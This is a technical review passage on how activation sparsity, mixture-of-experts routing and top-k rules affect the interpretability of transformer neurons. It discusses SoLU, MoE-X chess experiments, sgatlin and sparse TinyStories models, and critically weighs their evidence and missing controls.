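To check this, the researchers looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, before and after LayerNorm. Neurons that seemed interpretable had many more unrelated examples after LayerNorm, especially among their weak activations. One researcher then sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", particularly in descriptions of body parts, and found the same pattern. This test was informal and covered only one neuron, and the researcher knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from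 after, but the difference was striking enough that the team believed it.

The recovery in quality also suggests this, since performance returned once the model could use superposition again. This evidence is circumstantial, because LayerNorm may also have helped by making training more stable. The team also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between the ordinary model's and the SoLU model's. Some of the reported gain in interpretability may therefore have come from LayerNorm rather than from competition between neurons, though this control involved only 60 neurons.

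A later experiment suggests that SoLU and GELU models differ internally even when they perform equally well. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of another through a single trained linear layer. Feeding a SoLU model's running state into a GELU model raised prediction error more than the reverse did. They conjecture that SoLU reduces how much a layer can represent, which would mean that LayerNorm had not fully restored that capacity. But the models had only 9.4 and 13 million parameters. Two SoLU models also joined together more easily than two GELU models did, so part of the difference may come from how well a SoLU model's later layers work with another model's state.

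Other researchers used SoLU models because they considered them unusually interpretable. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) tested an automated method for describing neurons on a six-layer SoLU model, on the grounds that more of its neurons represent a single feature. But in a note added to *Softmax Linear Units* after publication, Anthropic wrote that a neuron's top examples show only whether it is monosemantic when strongly active. The team had hoped that such neurons would also tend to be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, at least when a model's design favors clean strong activations. SoLU's design does, so the rise from 35% to 60% is best read as a result about strong activations only.

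According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive to compress information through superposition. The review gives this as a reason to constrain the whole network. One way to do that is to make the weights sparse instead of the activations. In the models from OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. For simple behaviors, the researchers found small circuits in these models that a person can understand and that are sufficient to produce the behavior.

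### OpenAI's sparse activation function

In May 2023, OpenAI published a project that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The project also tried changing the activation function. Gabriel Goh suggested a sparse activation function, and Jeff Wu ran the experiments. The project relied on simulation scores rather than human ratings.

OpenAI's announcement lists three methods that raised these scores: changing the activation function, revising explanations in light of counterexamples, and using a more capable model to write the explanations. It does not report how much the new activation function raised the scores or how much it increased prediction error. The announcement therefore supports the claim that a model's design affects how well its neurons can be explained, but it can't be used to estimate how much sparsity helps.

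Any increase in prediction error matters because anyone can make a model more interpretable by making it worse at predicting text. Elhage and colleagues give the extreme example of replacing a neural network with a linear regression, which is easy to understand but would predict text very badly. If a sparse activation function raises both explanation scores and prediction error, the fair comparison is with a smaller ordinary model that has the same prediction error.

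The choice of evaluation text also matters more when activations are sparse. On random text, a neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 will often output only zeros, so its correlation with predicted activations is undefined. Mixing in top-activating text avoids this problem, but *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) points out that it tends to favor broad explanations. A sparse neuron may respond to only a narrow part of a pattern, and a broad explanation would then be wrong in most of the cases it covers. An improvement on the mixed text would be more convincing if it also appeared on a random sample large enough to contain the neuron's normal activity.

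In the same project, the team also searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that GPT-4 could explain well. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.718 for these directions on the mixed text, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. The search adjusted each direction to raise its score, which accounts for part of the gap. Still, the result shows that a layer can contain features that are easy to describe even when few of its neurons are, and these features would be hidden from a researcher who looked only at neurons.

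### Why clean neurons did not mean a faster model

SoLU does not save computation. Softmax never outputs zero, so a suppressed neuron keeps a small activation, like the 0.02 in the earlier example, and the computer still has to process its output vector. Elhage and colleagues found that SoLU slowed training by less than 1%.

An engineer could set SoLU's small activations to zero, but that would be risky if those activations carry the hidden features. In the table above, a cutoff of 0.5 after SoLU would leave the French signal unchanged and delete the code signal. The model would probably lose some of the quality that LayerNorm had restored.

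Meanwhile, efficiency research focused on activations that are exactly zero. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), published a few months after the SoLU paper, found such sparsity throughout trained transformers for both text and images. Much of their computation was multiplication by zero, although the hardware of the time was poorly suited to skipping it. Forcing further sparsity with a top-k rule also made models better calibrated and less sensitive to noisy training data and corrupted inputs. A model can have these properties without having neurons that people can interpret.

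Exact zeros prevent the specific problem that SoLU had. Once a top-k rule sets a neuron's activation to zero, a later LayerNorm cannot scale the original value back up. But a feature can still be spread over the neurons that remain active. In the example with French and code, a rule that keeps two of the four neurons would leave the code feature unchanged.

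## Wide, sparsely active feedforward layers: chess models, ReLU experts and sgatlin

The raters who judged SoLU models saw only each neuron's strongest activations. Chess models allow a stricter test, because the moves of a game determine the exact position of every piece, and an analyst can check every neuron against those positions. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used chess models to test whether wider and sparser MLP layers have more interpretable neurons. They then based a new kind of layer, MoE-X, on the results.

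### Why chess supplies a ground truth

Nobody has a complete list of the features a language model ought to represent, so we can't measure what share of them its neurons capture. Chess comes closer to having such a list. A chess model is given games as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learns to predict the next character. The text never includes the board position, but the eight-layer model studied in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) makes a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without tracking the board. Linear probes applied to the model's whole running state recover the position with an F1 of 0.98. The information is therefore present in the model, but whether single units carry it is an open question.

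Karvonen and colleagues describe a chess position with 768 yes-or-no properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares (for example, "white knight on f3"). They devised two scores for SAE features, and Yang and colleagues apply these scores to neurons.

The board-state coverage score asks whether each property has a neuron of its own:

1. Count a neuron as "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction t of the highest value it reaches on the data.
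2. Compute the neuron's F1 as a detector of the property.
3. Keep the best F1 over all neurons and over ten values of t, from 0 to 0.9.
4. Average these best values over all the properties.

As a formula, for a set G of properties,

coverage = (1/|G|) × Σ max F1(neuron i at cutoff t, property g)

where the sum runs over the properties g and the maximum over i and t. Because the search tries several cutoffs, coverage is less exposed than detection to the inflation described earlier, though it still favors wide layers.

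In board reconstruction, a neuron can represent several pieces at once. The analyst finds all neurons that predict a property with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 games, then predicts the property on 1,000 new games whenever any of those neurons is on. The score is the average F1 of the predicted boards. A neuron for "white pawn on e4 and white knight on f3" is a poor detector of either piece, because it misses most positions that have only one of them. But both pieces are present whenever it fires, so it raises the reconstruction score more than the coverage score.

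The best SAEs scored 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on reconstruction, compared with 0.11 and 0.01 on a copy of the model with random weights. These scores leave out pieces on their starting squares, whose presence is easy to guess from how far the game has gone. Including those pieces raises the reconstruction score of an SAE on the first layer from 0.01 to 0.52, even though that layer represents very little about the board. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites this result as a control for information available without any representation of the board.

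Both scores depend on which properties the researchers chose. A neuron that fires when a bishop is pinned would be easy to interpret but would add nothing to board-state coverage.

### Width and sparsity in dense chess models

Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer models in the style of GPT-2 and scored the neurons of the sixth MLP layer. In the width study, they first widened the layer from 256 to 2,048 neurons by enlarging the running state, keeping the width multiplier at 4. They then kept the state at 512 numbers and raised the multiplier from 2 to 16. Both changes increased coverage, but raising the multiplier increased it more for the same number of parameters. Coverage reached 0.53 at a multiplier of 16, compared with 0.45 for a model of similar total size with a multiplier of 4 and an added SAE.

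That comparison somewhat favors the wide model, because its matches could come from 8,192 neurons, while the SAE's could come from 4,096 features. But chance matches probably explain only a small part of the 0.53, since SAEs do so badly on a random network. Width seems to help, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

In the sparsity study, Yang and colleagues replaced GELU with ReLU or kept only the k largest activations. They also tried penalizing large activations, but this did little to reduce the number of active neurons. Sparser layers usually had higher coverage, and the gain was larger in bigger models. However, the sparsest layers did not always score best, and the team had difficulty identifying the best level of sparsity.

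An engineer choosing a sparsity level for speed removes as many activations as the model's quality allows, but coverage may not peak at that level. One possible reason, in chess models, is that a position can have up to 32 pieces, too many for a layer with only 16 active neurons to represent each with a separate neuron. Some neurons would have to represent combinations of pieces, or the layer would have to leave some pieces out. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

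### A mixture-of-experts layer as one wide, sparse MLP

A wide MLP layer is expensive, because every extra neuron adds computation on every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer avoids most of this cost. It contains several smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. With M experts, it computes

y = ω₁E₁(x) + … + ω_M E_M(x)

Eⱼ(x) = Wⱼ · f(Rⱼ x)

The router's weight ωⱼ is zero for every expert it does not select. Since ωⱼ is a single number, it can move inside the expert, next to the activations aⱼ = f(Rⱼ x):

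y = W₁(ω₁a₁) + … + W_M(ω_M a_M)

Placing the matrices side by side and stacking the scaled activations into one long list turns this into

y = W z, with W = [W₁ … W_M] and z = (ω₁a₁, …, ω_M a_M)

This is the formula for the output of a single MLP layer that contains all the experts' neurons. For example, eight experts with 2,048 neurons each make a layer of 16,384 neurons. If the router selects two experts, at least 12,288 activations are zero, so activation sparsity is at least 75%, even with GELU. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, write the gated expert layers of current language models as the same kind of sum.

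In an ordinary ReLU layer, a neuron's own pre-activation determines whether it is on. Despite the equivalence, the router in an MoE layer can also turn off 2,048 neurons at once, whatever their pre-activations. If a neuron's pre-activation is high for both French and code, but the router sends only French text to its expert, the scaled activation looks like that of a neuron that responds only to French. The scaled activation accurately describes what the neuron contributes, but its selectivity comes partly from the router. Yang and colleagues score the scaled activations, so their results measure neurons and router together.

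### ReLU experts and a router that favors sparse ones

A standard MoE layer still has dense activity inside each selected expert. MoE-X switches the experts to ReLU and routes each token to the experts predicted to have the fewest active neurons.

Counting the active neurons directly would require running every expert, which would defeat the purpose of routing. MoE-X estimates the count instead. For each expert, it treats the weights that the neurons give to input coordinate i as draws from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². A neuron's reading of x is then also normally distributed, with

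mean m = Σ μᵢxᵢ

variance s² = Σ σᵢ²xᵢ²

A neuron is active after ReLU when its reading is positive, so an expert with D neurons should have about D · Φ(m/s) active neurons, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With 2,048 neurons per expert, this gives about 325 active neurons for an expert with m/s = −1 and about 47 for one with m/s = −2. The router gives the second expert a higher score.

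The estimate tracked the real counts, with a correlation stronger than −0.95 between an expert's routing score and its number of active neurons. Because the routing score depends on the expert's own weights, training the model to favor an expert also pushes that expert toward sparser activity. With ReLU experts, the standard router left about 313 of the 16,384 neurons active on a token, and the new one left about 166, or 1%.

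Yang and colleagues compared MoE-X with other designs that use the same number of parameters on each token. The dense models had 4,096 neurons, and MoE-X and Switch, a standard MoE design, each had two active experts with 2,048:

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |
| Switch | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| Dense, GELU | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
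| PEER (single-neuron experts) | 0.323 | 0.426 | 0.214 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.215 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| Dense, gated (GEGLU) | 0.255 | 0.394 | 0.209 |

MoE-X had the highest interpretability scores without a loss of quality. But MoE-X and Switch have four times as many neurons in total as the dense models, so the table does not separate the effect of sparsity from that of width. The ReLU comparison is more informative because only the activation function changes. ReLU lowered both scores, contrary to the general trend in the sparsity study.

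The gated model predicted chess best among the dense models but had the lowest coverage of all. The scoring rule may partly explain the low coverage, because it counts a neuron as on only when its activation is positive. A gated neuron that responded to a knight on f3 with a strong negative activation would count as off. SoLU also did worse than GELU here, although Anthropic's raters had preferred SoLU neurons. The paper does not state whether it scored SoLU's activations before or after the extra LayerNorm, which could affect the result a good deal.

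The table's coverage scores are all well below the 0.53 from the width study, even though MoE-X has twice as many neurons as the model that scored 0.53. The paper does not explain the gap, so its scores are safer to compare within an experiment than across experiments.

### Reading the ablation table

To see which of the two changes was responsible, Yang and colleagues tested them separately on chess:

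| Experts | Router | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | standard | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | favors sparse experts | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | standard | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| ReLU | favors sparse experts | 0.428 | 0.840 |

With the standard router, replacing GELU with ReLU barely changed coverage, which went from 0.424 to 0.418, but raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829. Almost all of the 4,096 selected neurons were active in the GELU experts. ReLU cut the number of active neurons by a factor of about 13, but the best neuron for each piece was no better on average.

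The likely explanation is that the ReLU neurons became more selective but did not come to represent single pieces. A neuron that fires only on a particular arrangement of pieces predicts each of those pieces with high precision, which improves the reconstruction score. The arrangement could make perfect sense to a chess player or be arbitrary, and neither score would distinguish the two cases.

The ReLU experts must have learned different weights, because turning small values into zeros would not by itself explain the rise in reconstruction. GELU's output is negative or zero wherever ReLU's is zero, and a neuron with such an output is already off under the scoring rule. Applying ReLU to the finished GELU model's activations would therefore leave the scores nearly unchanged. A fairer test would still match the two kinds of neuron on firing rate before comparing precision.

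The new router by itself had little effect on coverage, lowering it by 0.020 with GELU experts and raising it by 0.010 with ReLU experts. The table gives one figure per setting, with no repeated training runs, so differences this small may be noise.

The training method made a larger difference. Yang and colleagues built MoE-X by "upcycling", or copying a trained dense model's weights into the experts and continuing to train. An MoE-X model trained from scratch scored 0.398 on coverage and 0.657 on reconstruction, while the original dense model, trained for longer with its design unchanged, scored 0.377 and 0.674. Much of MoE-X's final reconstruction score of 0.840 thus depends on upcycling. The team attributes this to experts that start from random weights remaining undertrained, because each expert processes only some of the tokens.

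### MoE-X on natural language

Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on web text in two sizes. The small version had a perplexity of 19.4 on OpenWebText, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 small, though it used 180 million parameters per token to GPT-2 small's 124 million. Replacing GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstructions raised its perplexity to 31.6. Interpreting MoE-X doesn't require this replacement, because its own neurons are the units to interpret.

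The team scored 1,000 randomly chosen neurons with the detection method of Paulo and colleagues. Neurons in the small MoE-X scored about as well as the features of an SAE on GPT-2 small, and those in the medium one scored better. This is encouraging, but MoE-X neurons fire much less often than GELU neurons, and the experiment did not control for firing rate.

The paper's examples are also rather simple. One neuron fires on times of day and another on ordinal numbers, but many of the rest respond to currency symbols, hashtags, ellipses or the colon in "12:30". Descriptions of such neurons easily get high scores, and Heap and colleagues found the same even for features of random networks.

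### Whether routing alone makes neurons cleaner

Switch's scores suggest that ordinary routing helps even without ReLU. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 existing language models, using probes for 58 concepts in code, LaTeX, grammar and text. A single expert neuron usually detected a concept better than a single neuron in a dense model, and models that selected a smaller share of their experts did best. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B.

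The method somewhat favors the expert models, however. Each probe saw only the tokens that the router had sent to its expert, and Herbst and colleagues reported the result for the best expert in the best layer. They balanced the examples before this filtering, so the tokens that reached an expert could still be unbalanced. If 90% of them are code, a probe that always answers "code" has an F1 of 0.95 without using the neuron. The result is good evidence that experts and their neurons together separate concepts well, but weaker evidence that the neurons do so by themselves.

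Toy models offer a cleaner comparison. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained small networks to compress and restore 100 artificial features. Splitting the same total capacity among more experts reduced superposition, with some loss of accuracy. But they point out that features can avoid interfering with each other and still not line up with individual neurons, which leaves the neurons polysemantic.

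*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) presents evidence that each expert handles a collection of separate, fine-grained features rather than a single concept. Zhou and colleagues likewise found neurons that matter for a particular domain, such as medicine or code, spread across experts that also serve other domains. Knowing which expert is active therefore does not tell an analyst what its neurons are doing.

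### sgatlin, a layer of single-neuron experts

If smaller experts help, the limit is an expert with just one neuron. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, proposed such a layer mainly to save computation and then examined it for interpretability. Its name, sgatlin, is short for "sparsely gated linear neurons". It computes

y = Σ gᵢ (uᵢ · x) wᵢ

where the sum covers only the k neurons with non-zero gates gᵢ. The activation of neuron i is gᵢ × (uᵢ · x), much as in a gated MLP, but a top-k rule replaces the smooth activation function. Once the layer has selected its neurons and their gates, the rest of the calculation is linear. As in a gated MLP, a neuron's activation can be negative.

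The layer computes two short lists of scores and gives each neuron one entry from each list, because scoring every neuron separately would be slow. With 100 entries per list, 200 scores are enough to rank 10,000 neurons. A full layer sums the outputs of 16 such groups, called channels, each with k = 8 active neurons. The largest configuration has about 200,000 neurons per layer, of which 128 are active on each token.

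As a side effect of this shortcut, neurons that share an entry tend to be active together, so the layer does not select each neuron independently. PEER, the earlier design that sgatlin builds on, uses the same shortcut. Yang and colleagues suspect that the shortcut explains PEER's low scores on chess, but they did not test this, and no one has reported chess scores for sgatlin.

### The comparison at equal compute

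Schug trained language models with a GELU MLP, SwiGLU, a standard MoE layer with 16 experts, PEER, or sgatlin, and compared them at four equal training budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. For each design and budget, Schug tried several model sizes, training smaller models on more text, and used the best one in the comparison. The sparser designs generally predicted text better, and sgatlin was competitive with or better than the others at all four budgets. Schug had tuned the learning rate on a SwiGLU model, so the settings did not favor sgatlin.

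The best sparse models used the same amount of arithmetic as the dense ones but had more parameters. Current hardware also handles dense arithmetic more efficiently, so sgatlin may well take longer to train than expected from the operation count.

Adding an activation function to the neurons raised perplexity from 18.2 to 20.6 with SiLU, 20.8 with GELU and 21.1 with ReLU. The increase was largest with ReLU, the only one of the three that would have added exact zeros beyond those from the top-k rule. Schug had no interpretability reason to accept a worse model in exchange for more sparsity.

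### What the study of factual recall tested

For the interpretability study, Schug trained a four-layer sgatlin model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and analyzed the whole pattern of gates in a layer. Similar patterns often had related meanings. The pattern for "dog" resembled those for "bunny" and "kitten", and names clustered near pronouns. But even the patterns closest to the one for "wore" had no apparent connection to the word.

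The causal test used pairs such as "turtle" and "slow" that often occur together in the stories. Schug gave the model "The turtle was", but replaced its gates with those from the same sentence about another noun. The model then read the original sentence through the neurons that it would have selected for the other one. With m as the model's preference for the original adjective over the other noun's adjective, the effect is

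effect = (m after replacement − m original) / (m other − m original)

A value of 0 means the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means the model fully switched to the other adjective. If m is 4 for the original sentence, −4 for the other sentence and 2 after the replacement, the effect is 0.25.

The effects were moderate, and larger when Schug replaced the gates at the noun than at "was", which suggests that the model retrieves the fact as soon as it processes the noun. Replacing the gates in all four layers had a much larger effect than replacing them in any one. So the selection of neurons influences which fact the model retrieves.

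The study shows that sgatlin's gates carry meaning, but not that the design made the model easier to interpret. It had no dense model for comparison. Replacing the gates of a SwiGLU model might shift its answers just as much, and its activation patterns might also group animals and names together. The study also did not test whether any single neuron has an understandable role. It changed all of a layer's gates together and included no neuron descriptions, detection scores or coverage scores.

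A similar layer gives some idea of what individual neurons in such a design might look like. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained a model whose 8,192 experts each consist of one SiLU neuron, and inspected the ten words that each output vector promotes most. Blocking one neuron associated with words such as "before" and "after" lowered the probability of such words by 34%, while blocking a random neuron had no effect. They call the experts "monosemantic by construction" in the abstract because each reads one direction and writes one direction, but so does every neuron in a plain MLP, and a single direction can respond to several concepts. They classified about 15% of the neurons as clear specialists and 65% as moderately polysemantic.

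## Language models trained from scratch with top-k activations

MoE-X and sgatlin use a router to choose neurons. With a plain top-k rule, the layer instead computes every neuron's activation and keeps only the k largest. Two research groups have trained language models from scratch with this rule, hoping to make them easier to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues applied it to the MLP neurons of very small models, with baselines that separate the effect of sparsity from that of width. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied it to the output of whole layers, in models with up to about 1 billion parameters.

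### The Sparse Transformer

An MLP layer in the Sparse Transformer computes

MLP(x) = W · TopK(ReLU(R x))

With k = 2, for example, readings of (5, −1, 3, 2) become (5, 0, 3, 0). The output is therefore a sum of at most k neurons' output vectors, each with a positive weight.

All 35 models have five layers and a running state of 256 numbers. Their width multipliers are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64, and k is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. Each trained on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories that Schug also used. All used the same random seed and data order.

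Top-k layers tend to accumulate dead neurons, because a neuron outside the top k has no effect on the output and so learns nothing from that token. A neuron that never makes the top k never learns. The team therefore checked the neurons every 1,000 training steps and gave new random weights to any that fired on fewer than five tokens in a million. This worked well except in the widest and sparsest models. In layers with 16,384 neurons, 22.9% were dead at k = 8 and 15.7% at k = 16. For its interpretability tests, the team instead used a model with 8,192 neurons per layer and k = 8, in which 3.5% of neurons were dead. Cetin and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that very sparse models perform better with measures against dead neurons.

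### The cost in prediction and computation

The team measured quality by validation loss, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct next token. A simple formula fits the losses of the 35 models well (R² = 0.944):

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × k^(−0.015)

Here M is the width multiplier. Both exponents are small, so only a large change in width or k changes the loss much. Reducing k from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models could also be very sparse without getting worse at predicting text.

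The disadvantage is larger compared with an ordinary layer, which has no limit on active neurons. The model with k = 8 needs eight times as many neurons (8,192) to predict text about as well as an unrestricted model with 1,024.

It also needs more computation. The layer has to compute all 8,192 readings to find the eight largest activations, so it can skip only the output vectors. Each layer therefore does about 2.1 million multiplications per token, compared with 0.5 million in the unrestricted layer that predicts equally well. Korznikov and colleagues offer the model as a testbed for interpretability methods, not as a way to save computation. A faster version would need a shortcut for finding the top neurons, such as sgatlin's.

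### The detection scores

The team scored 100 randomly chosen neurons from each of four models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a description of each neuron from its top-activating passages, then used the description to classify 10 new examples where the neuron was active and 10 where it was inactive.

| Active neurons allowed | Neurons per layer | Detection score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
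| No limit | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| No limit (equal loss) | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| No limit (equal width) | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model scores 0.20 higher than the unrestricted model of equal width, and the two differ only in the top-k rule. This gap is about three quarters of the sparse model's lead over the unrestricted model that predicts equally well. Width may explain the rest, but its effect is uncertain because the intervals for the two unrestricted models overlap.

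This large difference is stronger evidence than the chess ablations, where replacing GELU with ReLU improved one score and barely changed the other. It shows that, at least in small models, adding a strict top-k rule to an otherwise identical layer can make its neurons much easier to describe.

### Whether rare firing explains the gap

The sparse neurons also fire much less often than the others, and the paper reports no comparison at matched firing rates. Some of the gap could therefore come from removing weak activations rather than from what the neurons learned.

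The test limits this effect somewhat because it draws active examples in proportion to their strength. But if a neuron has 20 activations of strength 2 for every one of strength 10, 80% of the examples will be weak, even though the strong activation is five times as likely to be drawn as any single weak one.

An earlier paper with the same first author gives some idea of how much rare firing alone helps interpretability. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 features active on each token. The average feature therefore fired on about 0.2% of tokens, nearly as rarely as the neurons of the Sparse Transformer. In one version, each feature kept its random input weights, and training changed only its threshold and output direction. Only about 30% of these features scored above 0.7 on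 a very similar detection test, while ordinary SAE features averaged 0.90.

So rare firing does not produce a score like 0.866 when the input weights are random. But the neurons of a trained dense model have learned input weights, so they might score much better than neurons with random weights once their weak activations are removed. Measuring how much better would require a matched comparison on the same models.

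Another version of the SAE could learn its input weights freely but had to keep its output directions close to their random starting values. It still averaged 0.88 on detection. Detection tests only when a unit fires, so a high score does not show whether the vector the unit adds to the state means anything.

### Weak activations in the neuron profiles

Korznikov and colleagues also published profiles of 20 randomly chosen neurons, four from each layer, and found an understandable role for every one. One neuron fires on planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another on loud noises, and another on the verb "listen" when a character did not listen. The profiles include weak activations as well as strong ones, whereas Anthropic's blinded ratings of SoLU neurons used only strong ones.

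Some descriptions still fit when the neuron fires weakly. For example, a neuron in the second layer or later responds to the moral of a story. It fires most strongly on "lesson" in "learned a hard lesson", and at a tenth of that strength it still fires on phrases such as "learned that". Other descriptions fit less well as the activation weakens. One neuron fires most strongly on the colon or dash just before a surprise, in phrases like "something they had never seen before:". At half strength, two of the four examples are the first word after such punctuation, but the others are "day" in "Earlier that day" and "a" in "Maybe it's a lion". At a tenth of its maximum, the examples include "that" in "she heard that" and "it" in "didn't like it", which have little to do with surprises. These weak activations were still among the eight largest in the layer, so the model used them.

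This neuron fires on 0.45% of tokens, more than four times the average. A few profiles can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that some neurons have a clear meaning only when strongly active, even under an extremely strict top-k rule. The researchers also labeled these neurons themselves and show no profiles from the dense models for comparison.

TinyStories makes the task easier, too. GPT-4 wrote the stories in simple language, and they repeat stock phrases such as "from that day on". Many of the neurons respond to one such phrase or to a single word like "who" or "today", so they are easy to describe. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that models this small can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge about the world.

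### How far the result extends to models made sparse for speed

The Sparse Transformer keeps eight of 8,192 neurons active, so its average firing rate is about 0.1%. Most models designed for speed keep far more neurons active, often between 8% and 25%. Even the model of Cetin and colleagues keeps about 0.5% active, and they found that quality began to decline below that level. They analyzed how many neurons fire, but not what each one responds to.

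The team scored only one sparse model, so it is unclear whether most of the improvement appears at moderate sparsity or only near 0.1%. Scores may not rise steadily as k falls, since Yang and colleagues found that the sparsest layers in chess models did not always score best.

The baselines also use plain ReLU layers, so the experiment does not test whether a top-k rule makes the neurons of gated layers easier to interpret. The intervals in the table reflect only the choice of neurons. Each setting was trained only once, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary between runs, although this variation alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.20.

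Anyone could answer several of these questions cheaply, because Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 models, with checkpoints from every tenth of training. The highest average firing rate that each sparse model can have is k divided by the number of neurons:

| Neurons per layer | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.1% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 512 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
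| 1,024 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 2,048 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 4,096 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 8,192 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 16,384 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Scoring the four sparse models with 8,192 neurons would show how interpretability changes with k at a fixed width. Scoring models with the same firing rate but different widths would help separate the effects of firing rate and width. For example, the grid has layers of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 neurons at a firing rate of 0.8%. The models at 6.3% and 12.5% are close to the sparsity engineers typically use, though their layers have at most 1,024 neurons.

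The missing control for firing rate could come from applying a cutoff to the unrestricted model with 8,192 neurons, so that each neuron is active on only 0.1% of tokens. If this raised the model's score from 0.667 to nearly 0.866, training with the top-k rule would have added little.

### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

If few neurons are active, it should also be easier to find the ones behind a particular prediction. Korznikov and colleagues looked for circuits, meaning small groups of neurons that together produce a behavior. They began with the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", to which the model adds "eat" with a probability of 0.98. They ranked neurons by how much each affected this probability, then searched for a small group that did well on two measures:

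faithfulness = P(circuit alone) / P(full model)

completeness = P(circuit removed) / P(full model)

They measure faithfulness after setting every neuron outside the circuit to zero, and completeness after setting every neuron inside it to zero. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Eleven neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.20. Some respond to words in the prompt, such as "for" and "something". One responds to a character's hunger, and later ones promote "eat". Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" and "ate" much less likely. That fits its description, although a ReLU neuron can never have a negative activation in normal use.

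The team repeated the search on 15 more prompts. For 14 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. The exception was "He wrapped the gift in colorful shiny", where the model predicts "paper".

Completeness was less consistent. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons alone preserved 96% of the probability of "mirror", but removing them still left 90% of it, so other neurons could evidently produce the same word. When the team allowed 20 neurons per circuit, removing the circuit cut the probability to a fifth or less for 11 of the 16 prompts.

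As a control, the researchers removed 11 random neurons, which left the probability of "eat" almost unchanged. This is a weak test because the average neuron fires on one token in a thousand, so 11 random ones will probably all be inactive on a ten-word prompt, and removing inactive neurons changes nothing. Random neurons that were active on the prompt would have made a better comparison.

The researchers also extracted no circuits from their dense models. Dense models can have small circuits too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control an ordinary model's behavior on a test of subject–verb agreement. The difference between 12 and 100 neurons could come from sparsity, but also from the much simpler training text or from the choice of prompts, which all had a target word with a probability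 above 80%.

### Compressing the sparse layer into a dense one

The superposition hypothesis treats a dense layer as a compressed version of a much wider, sparser one. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by distillation, training a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the third of the sparse model's five MLP layers, which has 8,192 neurons. Given the same inputs, the dense layer reproduced the sparse layer's outputs well but not exactly, with 7.8% of the squared error of a trivial prediction.

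To match sparse neurons with dense ones, they measured each dense neuron's average activation on the tokens where a given sparse neuron was active. They then divided each average by the sum of the averages to get that dense neuron's share. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of a typical sparse neuron's total. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's total.

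In one example of this mixing, four sparse neurons contributed most to a single dense neuron. The first fires on "own" and promotes body parts, the second fires on "they" and promotes verbs, the third fires on "together" and promotes words such as "again", and the fourth fires on "upon" and promotes expressions of time. A person who saw only the dense neuron would struggle to find one description for it.

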